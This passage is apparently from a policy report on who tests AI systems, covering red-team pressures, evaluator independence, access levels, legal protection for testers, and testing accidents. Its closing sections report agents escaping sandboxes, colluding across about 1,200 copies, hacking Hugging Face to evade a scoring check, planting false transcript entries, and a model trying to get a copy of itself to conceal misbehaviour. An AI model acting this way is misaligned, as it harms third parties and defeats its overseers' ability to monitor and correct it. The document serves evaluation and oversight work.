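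Eleven accounts described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release. Ren and colleagues call this "the last pass". At that stage, a serious finding could delay the launch. One tester said his boss hinted on the fifth day that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team broke into the system behind a weather-forecasting product and generated false disaster reports. Managers first thought the reports might make good social-media promotion, then angrily ordered the team to stop attacking.

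Both of these testers worked for outsourcing firms, so hiring outsiders did not remove the pressure. One researcher said that internal testers also tend to look for faults in the places their colleagues have already defended, if they know how those colleagues trained the model.

Some testers had little freedom to look beyond a list of terms. At a social media company whose AI system comments on users' posts, four people each monitored a set of keywords, and one of them said their discussions never went beyond the list. The outside expert tested a government chatbot using a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms from government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them.

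Running a system and checking its output against a list of forbidden words is dynamic testing, but it finds only what a simple filter could catch. If the refund agent's testers worked this way, they would record a pass whenever the agent politely paid a refund on someone else's order.

The lists also suit companies that want to do only what regulators check. An engineer at an online shopping company told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in its industry, because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

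Subject experts widened the search, but they could not always predict how users would react. Psychologists advising one company on an AI therapy product supplied standard questionnaires that worked in a clinic. Users often found them confusing or unsatisfactory when an AI system sent them, so the company had to shorten them. Another company surveyed its users and found that older people who had received one false warning were unlikely to trust the product again, an effect that counting false warnings would not have shown.

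Few of the red teams did this kind of research. When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague and inconsistent. The testers also often had little authority. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

The study is too small to show how common these problems are, and some participants were recruited through others. The keyword lists also partly reflect China's controls on political content. Pressure to let the defenders win is probably more widespread. The admiral who overruled the umpires before Midway similarly favored the side being tested.

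A company can reduce this pressure with little effort by writing down what counts as failure before the test begins, as in the refund agent's plan, and having the testers report to someone who is not responsible for the launch date. Ren and colleagues also recommend starting red teaming early in development, when the design is easier to change.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An outside evaluator can often publish findings that an employee could only report internally, but publication helps less if the developer ignores the findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examined 449 evaluation reports released by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

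The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk, and for 154 of those (86 percent) they found no specific and proportionate public response from the developer. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the developer publicly linked to the finding.

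That last condition matters a great deal because a developer might fix a fault without announcing it, discover the fault independently and give the evaluator no credit, or keep quiet about a new safeguard so that attackers learn less about it. The 86 percent is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often companies ignored significant findings than as an estimate. But customers and regulators can't distinguish an unannounced repair from no repair, and the evaluator often can't either.

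The Belfer Center team found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and that only one case involved binding action. The team compared evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the fixes. This seems right, because a better evaluator would add more findings, while a duty to respond within, say, 30 days would make the existing ones more useful.

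### Who counts as qualified and independent?

The most detailed rules on testers' qualifications are in the EU's Code of Practice. Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers internal and external teams alike. A team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The appendix suggests three ways to show this:

- a relevant PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience;
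- having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

The team also needs enough computing power, staff, engineering help and time. Under the appendix, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The four interns in the interview study would probably not qualify under these rules, but a gifted attacker without a degree might qualify, because the qualifications are only indicative and equivalent experience counts.

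Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators in addition to the internal team, with two exceptions. The first is for models that are similarly safe to an earlier one. The second is for developers that search early (for example, through a public call open for 20 business days) and promptly notify the evaluators they identify, but still fail to appoint a qualified one. These developers must then take the missing evaluation into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could make the scarcity worse by offering a low fee or unattractive terms.

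External evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect confidential information if they need access to it. None of these qualifications is financial. A year after the Code's publication, the AI Office was still working out what "independent" should require in practice. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop planned for July on what independence and qualifications to expect.

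The rules for experts appointed by the European Commission itself are stricter about ties to industry. Under Article 3 of Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider whether it has appointed her before, and any contracts she has had over at least the previous 12 months with any provider, including the one under evaluation. She must declare her interests and stay independent throughout. The provider may object to her if it gives reasons, and the Commission may end the appointment if serious doubts arise or she fails to protect confidential information.

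Article 4 lets the Commission choose experts through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or through public procurement. The Commission can also directly appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel.

A recent contract counts against an expert but does not automatically exclude her. An automatic ban would be simpler, but it might exclude many of the people who know frontier models well, since they often learned about them by working with developers.

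In the United States, several states have started to regulate auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, which the advocacy group published on 28 October 2026, describes measures in California, Virginia and Illinois as enacted this year. The three are at different stages:

| Measure | What it does | What it leaves for later |
|---|---|---|
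| California's SB 813 | Tells a state agency to convene groups that will set standards for independent verification organisations | The standards |
| California's AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and bans unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits | Proof of skill, unless registration comes to depend on the SB 813 standards |
| Virginia's HB 797 | Tells a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend a law | The licence itself, which legislators may consider in early 2027 |

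Illinois's annual audit created demand for auditors, but Virginia does not license any yet. California's ban could also affect red teams, depending on whether their work counts as an "AI audit".

The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's books. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's. But Andersen's valuable reputation did not stop it from approving false accounts, and the firm collapsed only because someone discovered the fraud. If an auditor approves a weak test of a frontier model, there may be no bankruptcy to expose it.

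### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, he proposed that each frontier developer embed a team of outside evaluators, with ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.

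Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. The comparison is imperfect because bank supervisors work for a public authority and the bank can't remove them. Anthropic adopted the arrangement voluntarily, though Amodei also called on governments to require it of other frontier developers.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving this access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said evaluators should not hold equity in or depend on the company they evaluate.

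Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, desks and access to internal tools, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

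Critics had already objected to giving evaluators desks at the company and to letting the company redact their findings. In Krywko's article, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo predicts that evaluators who join staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei answers that Anthropic may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Edwards is still wary because she expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

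Chiodo's criticisms conflict, because he also says auditors primarily need access to people, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. It is hard to spend months talking to engineers without getting to know them, and that familiarity raises the risk of capture. Rotating the evaluators, paying them from a fund the company doesn't control, and having colleagues who never visit the company review their drafts would all reduce that risk without ending the conversations.

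Another criticism is that Anthropic shouldn't design its own supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Anthropic will choose its own evaluators until a law changes this, but it has proposed legislation that would partly address the problem. According to The Decoder, the proposal would require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent companies from picking the most lenient one, a practice called "evaluator shopping". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding.

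Testers also need skill, in addition to access and independence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed the importance of evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Chiodo would go further and match each role on the development team with one on the audit team. METR's six employees are unlikely to manage that at a company of Anthropic's size.

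### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic offers an early test of these arguments. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

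METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. On the benchmark index behind the estimate, the rate was 1.9 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A calculation that included other developers' models gave 1.4.

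The results are evidence that evaluators don't simply adopt the views of the company they evaluate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

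In a review published in May, before it began working on site, METR (2026) wrote of an earlier Anthropic risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Eleven weeks on site therefore did not end its willingness to disagree. Chiodo doesn't say how long it takes for evaluators and staff to become almost friends, and a longer stay would be a harder test of his prediction.

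The worry about redaction looks better founded. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That may be a good reason for safety, but a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons, much as Edwards predicted. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence shows.

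The assessment is not a clean test of the arrangement announced in October, because METR began work a month before Amodei's essay and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The categories of information that Anthropic can redact under the October arrangement are narrower, at least on paper. A fairer test will be whether future reports under those terms contain more of the evidence.

METR's evaluators mainly analysed data and interviewed staff. This was a sensible way to measure how fast research was moving, but it was not a red-team exercise. The work shows that outsiders can publicly correct a developer's account of itself, though not whether an embedded team would be good at making a model fail.

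### Testers for the refund agent

The retailer can get most of what it needs from its own staff and a modest outside contract.

| Task | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Check permissions and spending limits | The developers who built the agent | They can read the code, and a static tool can check their work |
| Write the dishonest stories | Customer service staff with the two testers | The staff have heard real excuses, and the testers did not build the agent |
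| Attack the refund tool and plant text in attachments | An outside security firm on a fixed fee | It knows attacks from other companies and doesn't share the builders' assumptions |
| Look for honest customers whom the agent turns away | A dozen paid customers, including older people and some who write in other languages | They notice confusion that employees no longer see |
| Decide whether the agent may launch | A manager whose bonus does not depend on the launch date | She has less reason to let the defenders win |

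Rewarding customers who report faults would also be worthwhile after launch, but the retailer should pay more for a report of a leaked address than for a report of a mistaken $20 refund. The possible losses are too small to justify involving a government institute or an embedded evaluator.

### Testers for a frontier model

A frontier developer's own team should test throughout training, since nobody else can examine every unfinished version. A government institute should repeat the most important tests on biological weapons and cyberattacks, because its specialists may know about threats that a company can't legally learn about. Clinicians and people who have used chatbots in a crisis should test how the model treats users in distress, which an institute focused on national security may overlook.

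Safeguards need a different mix of testers. Expert attackers hired before release can spend weeks adapting to one defence, and a bounty after release brings in people with ideas the experts didn't have. The company should pay the bounty for a working attack even if the attack embarrasses it.

An independent evaluator is most valuable when the developer has the strongest interest in a particular answer, such as whether a model deceives its testers or whether the company has crossed one of its own thresholds. Someone other than the developer should assign this evaluator and control its funding. The evaluator should have the right to publish, and the developer should have to answer each serious finding by a fixed date. Whoever found a fault should test the repair, because they know which variations of the attack nearly worked.

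## What access and legal protection do outside testers need?

Even a skilled, independent tester can miss a fault without enough access to the system. An ordinary customer account is enough to discover that the refund agent pays out on the wrong order, but testers need more access to find out whether a frontier model could help build a weapon once somebody gets past its safeguards. Outside testers of frontier models have usually had less time than is appropriate under the EU's Code of Practice, and uninvited testers risk losing their accounts or being sued.

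### From a customer account to the weights

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Black-box testers send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Grey-box testers also see some of the model's internal workings or train it further on their own data. White-box testers can inspect and change the model's internal activity and choose exactly how to retrain it. The table divides these levels further and adds access to internal documents.

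| Access | What it adds | What a tester without it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use after release | The product as customers get it | A filter that worked in the test copy but fails in the live product |
| Use before release | Time to act on the findings | A danger that would have led the developer to delay the launch |
| A version with fewer safeguards | Answers that the released model refuses to give | Knowledge of weapons that stays hidden until someone finds a jailbreak |
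| Visible reasoning | The steps that led to an answer | A model that fails a test on purpose |
| Output probabilities | The chance of each possible next word | A forbidden tool call that happens once in a million conversations |
| Further training | A version that the tester has retrained | A harmful skill that returns after a little retraining |
| Weights and internal activity | What happens inside the model | A backdoor whose trigger nobody has guessed |
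| Internal documents | The company's own tests and incidents | Misbehaviour that only the company's staff have seen |

To support any claim about what a model can do, testers need a version with fewer safeguards. Developers call a version "helpful-only" if they haven't trained it to refuse harmful requests. If a released model refuses to answer 300 questions about nerve agents, a tester can't tell whether it knows the answers. In April 2026, SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology, examined two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter switched off. On tests of expert knowledge, the model scored higher than all the human experts. That result doesn't measure how well the filter works, so someone also has to test the model with its safeguards on.

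White-box access is promising, but the case for it is less settled. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on openly available models in which it exposed harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting missed. As of January 2026, however, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model. Even full access to the weights would not reveal the cryptographic backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

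### What the developer knows

Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of information that help a tester: the training data, the settings of the deployed product, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Each can range from a brief statement to a complete record. For example, a developer might only confirm that its own tests didn't contradict the evaluator's, or it might share the transcripts, which let an outsider check whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

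A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much outside testers can depend on information from the developer. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that the model could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model kept cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither figure. It relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

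OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these. But it warned that if future models misbehave less openly, they may simply have become better at evading the monitoring. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't show whether this has happened, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

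Outside testers also need to check a developer's documents. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence for the earlier review included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Evaluators often have to take such answers on trust. METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's assertions about the model's training.

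### Time, and how the parts fit together

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses with tools they already have. They rarely have time to design a new test or repeat one that went wrong. A longer period lets them do both, but it may delay the launch. The developer may also keep changing the model during that time and release a different version from the one the evaluators studied.

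More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, a tester who can see output probabilities needs fewer runs to reach a precise estimate. But a tester with only four days can make little use of a thousand pages of documents, and no amount of documentation lets her test how a model behaves after retraining.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels:

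| Level | Model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including reasoning and a helpful-only version | Basic, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Adds retraining, output probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds product settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | A large jump in ability |
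| AL3 | Adds full access to internal activity and filters | Adds complete test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | A release that depends on the result |

They think developers could offer AL2 now. That seems plausible, since companies have previously given outsiders most of its parts, though rarely together.

### What the Code asks for

Appendix 3.4 of the Code of Practice requires "adequate access" for model evaluators, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to outside evaluators. This access includes, as appropriate, the model's reasoning, its internal activity, and raw outputs such as the scores it gives each possible next word. It also includes the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also receive relevant information, such as the model's standing instructions, training data, test sets and past results.

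The appendix's usual minimum of 20 business days has to cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests. The developer's engineering support is meant partly to catch software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

The words "as appropriate" leave developers a lot of discretion. Charnock and colleagues interpret the Code as requiring at least AL1, but a developer could argue that a particular cyber test doesn't require any training data. The 20 days are an example, so a shorter test doesn't automatically breach the Code.

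### What evaluators have received

The next table compares the access that developers have reported. Most of the 2025 figures come from a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, and most of the 2026 figures come from its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The period for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, an AI-assisted compilation that quotes the developers' own reports.

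| Model | Deepest access reported | Longest period reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Pre-release version | Less than a week |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Helpful-only version | Two to three weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Filters off | Three to five weeks |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Helpful-only version | More than five weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Pre-release version | About a week |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | Pre-release version with visible reasoning | Not stated |
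| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Filters off | Two to three weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Helpful-only version, with visible reasoning on request | Two to three weeks |
| Muse Spark (2026) | Helpful-only version | Not stated |

Only Grok 4's outside testers clearly had access for more than four weeks. Its developer, xAI, did not name them, so the period cannot be confirmed with them, and Charnock and colleagues found no company that seemed to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. None of the periods reported for 2026 reaches four weeks, and Google's longest was shorter than its longest in 2025. The depth of access has held up better. Several developers now let outsiders test versions with few or no safeguards, but none of those in the table reported giving access to weights.

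Short access periods limit what outside testers can conclude. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, according to miclchen's compilation. Apollo Research first received a version of the model 12 days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Declining was more useful than giving a rushed assessment, but it left the public without Apollo's conclusions about the model.

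When testers get access can matter as much as how long they have it. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before launch and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. AISI needed perhaps a few days with the version OpenAI was about to release, and another two weeks with an earlier version would not have helped.

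Separating testing from launches is one way to avoid the rush. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning and a wide range of non-public information. But any of the four could have withdrawn silently partway through. An evaluator who depends on such permission can't promise the public another evaluation next year.

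### Access by order, without logs

The European Commission does not need the provider's permission. Article 2 of Regulation 2026/1755 gives it a right to the same access as the provider's employees, which can include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and alter the system while it is running. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify demanding the weights just to check whether a chatbot's filter works. The Commission can also set a deadline and a minimum speed. Speed matters because, at one reply a minute, 600 conversations of 20 messages each would take more than eight days.

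Logging could distort a test if the Commission did not have it disabled. Suppose the refund agent grants refunds for 20 percent of dishonest stories, and its developers read the testers' 30 stories in the logs and train the agent to refuse them. Repeating the test then finds no failures, but dishonest customers with new stories still get refunds 20 percent of the time. A developer that watches a test live could also strengthen a filter halfway through, so that the two halves test different systems. Logs could also reveal a government's questions about weapons, which may be secret.

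A provider that disables logs can't investigate faults that only the logs would show, and it may not notice that somebody has stolen an evaluator's password. The Regulation allows disabling logs only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A sensible compromise would be for the provider to record who connects and how much data leaves its servers, but not the prompts. The evaluator would keep the transcripts and hand over the failures afterwards.

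Companies' voluntary practices for handling outside testers' data vary. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it neither logs nor keeps testers' inputs and outputs unless the testers agree to share them. OpenAI offers not to retain data on request, if technically feasible. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluations without the evaluator's express permission.

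### Testers whom nobody invited

Uninvited testers have found many of the known faults in AI products, but usage policies often forbid the requests that red-team testers have to make. A company can respond by closing a tester's account or suing her. Stanford HAI summarises a review of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Its brief adds that companies often suspend researchers who report flaws.

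In the United States, two older laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans unauthorised access to computers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks, such as encryption, on copyrighted works. Security research has some protection under section 1201, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that AI research for other purposes probably does not. Someone who breaks a lock to find out whether a model discriminates may therefore have less legal protection than someone who does it to find a security flaw. The Copyright Office and the Department of Justice have acknowledged the gap, but good-faith AI research still has no clear exemption.

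Invited testers can have this problem too. The retailer can allow a security firm to attack its own refund agent, but it can't waive the rules of the company that supplies the model. The retailer should get that company's written permission before the firm starts.

Researchers have proposed a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the proposal's lead author describes it as a voluntary commitment by companies and complains that suspended researchers get no proper explanation or process. About 350 researchers signed an open letter asking for basic protections and fairer access.

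In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others, published a ready-made framework that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith AI testing. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes it as a shared standard. The framework extends one that HackerOne introduced for security research in 2022, according to SecurityBrief UK's *HackerOne launches safe harbour to protect AI testers* (2026). Written authorisation is valuable because anti-hacking laws mostly depend on whether access was authorised. But a company's promise doesn't bind anyone else, such as a prosecutor or a customer whose messages the tester happened to read.

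Bug bounties offer testers some protection but often require them to keep their findings confidential. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many questions, and that participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar attack on GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, and its non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. Google lets researchers decide when to publish but expects notice. xAI's programme excludes model behaviour, so it wouldn't cover someone who gets Grok to give dangerous advice. Four of the nine companies surveyed had no public programme.

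### The Code's promise not to retaliate

For models already on the market, Measure 3.5 of the Code goes further and commits signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning of both where available. Signatories also publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing the results, which presumably rules out closing an evaluator's account as well as suing.

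The promise holds as long as the evaluator meets five conditions:

- She doesn't intentionally disrupt the service without permission.
- She doesn't intentionally access or use sensitive user data unlawfully. If she comes across any, she collects only what she needs, doesn't spread it, and deletes it as soon as the law allows.
- She doesn't intentionally use her access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety.
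- She doesn't use her findings to threaten anyone. Disclosing them on an agreed timetable doesn't count as a threat.
- She follows the company's published procedure for disclosing faults.

Under that procedure, the company can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless it needs longer, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. Those six weeks give a developer a reasonable chance to repair a filter. But the exception could make the limit meaningless, because publishing almost any working jailbreak for biological weapons would increase the risk until someone fixes the flaw.

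The promise also protects only "independent external evaluators", which probably excludes a student who tests a chatbot without applying for access. The 30-day limit applies only to testing after release. Appendix 3.5, on evaluations before release, has no equivalent, so a contract can be stricter. METR notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol's risks that depended on non-public information, although OpenAI did not use that right to change them.

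### What wider access can cost

The worst loss would be theft of the weights, because the thief could remove the safeguards and the developer couldn't take the weights back. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can do much grey-box and even white-box work while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Some risk remains, since researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a closed model's design. A malicious evaluator could also use a helpful-only version to help with a cyberattack, and an evaluator's notes on how to get past a filter are dangerous if someone steals her laptop.

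Sharing internal records can also put customers' privacy at risk, because the records may contain their conversations. A tester who investigates the refund agent's past mistakes needs the trace of each tool call, but she rarely needs a customer's name or address. The retailer can remove those details before sharing the records, or recreate the case with a fictitious customer.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms, and access to only what each evaluator needs. These measures take staff time, and some newer tools for private access are still slow on large computations. The argument is persuasive for helpful-only versions and visible reasoning, which developers already provide remotely, but weaker for copies of the weights. Banks use reading rooms to protect documents,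 not files that could be worth billions to a foreign government.

To test the refund agent, the outside security firm needs test accounts, the agent's instructions, the tool traces and a copy of the shop with invented customers. It doesn't need the model's weights. The firm's contract should name the systems it may attack, include the model supplier's permission, and let the firm publish its findings 30 business days after reporting them.

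## Can the testing itself cause harm?

Dynamic testing can cause harm because it makes the system act. If someone has connected the test copy of the refund agent to the real payment account, a tester can pay someone by mistake, which a reviewer who only reads the agent's permissions cannot do. Static analysis has its own risks, such as the theft of a laptop full of customer records, but it doesn't run the system. A badly contained test of a shop's agent might issue a few wrong refunds, but one at OpenAI in July 2026 led to a break-in at another company.

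### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it did not intend to release, could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The tests ran in sandboxes meant to keep the models off the internet, but the agents got out. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, gained access to some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

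OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, and contacted Hugging Face the next day. The company says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

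The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents seem to have attacked another company mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same findings, reports that within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked for every task. But they expected the scorer to check how they had reached each answer and disqualify cheats,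 so they wanted to learn how to get past that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built it.

The evidence for this motive is the agents' written reasoning, in about 1,300 long transcripts. METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries that the agents had planted, though all the ones METR saw were small. OpenAI limited the investigation mostly to one week and excluded the question of how well its safeguards had worked. METR's findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but not of whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

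According to OpenAI's own report, an internal team saw agents in May using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in a cyber evaluation, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The next day, OpenAI discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. It made repairs and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

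The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major developers. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

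### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. On 20 September, another agent got out of a training sandbox and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert (Stan, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

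In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it no longer relies on a model's good behaviour during research and now depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. A Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists three barriers around each job: a sandbox, a virtual machine, and a boundary that cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. Models in training use a stored copy of the web instead of live pages.

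OpenAI then red-teamed the barriers by telling its strongest models to break out, in tests that used hundreds of billions of tokens. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that some models escaped their sandboxes and others found ways to communicate between isolated machines. OpenAI contributed repairs to several free software projects that other companies also use, including Linux.

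The third change is a central system for stopping jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to decide. OpenAI had said in August that its teams should pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. The September run continued for much longer than that. A faster system would have helped only if the delay came after the decision to stop the run.

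Static analysis can check part of each measure.

| Measure | What a static check can confirm | What needs a live test |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training and evaluation | Job records show that nothing covered by the pause ran | Little, if the records are complete |
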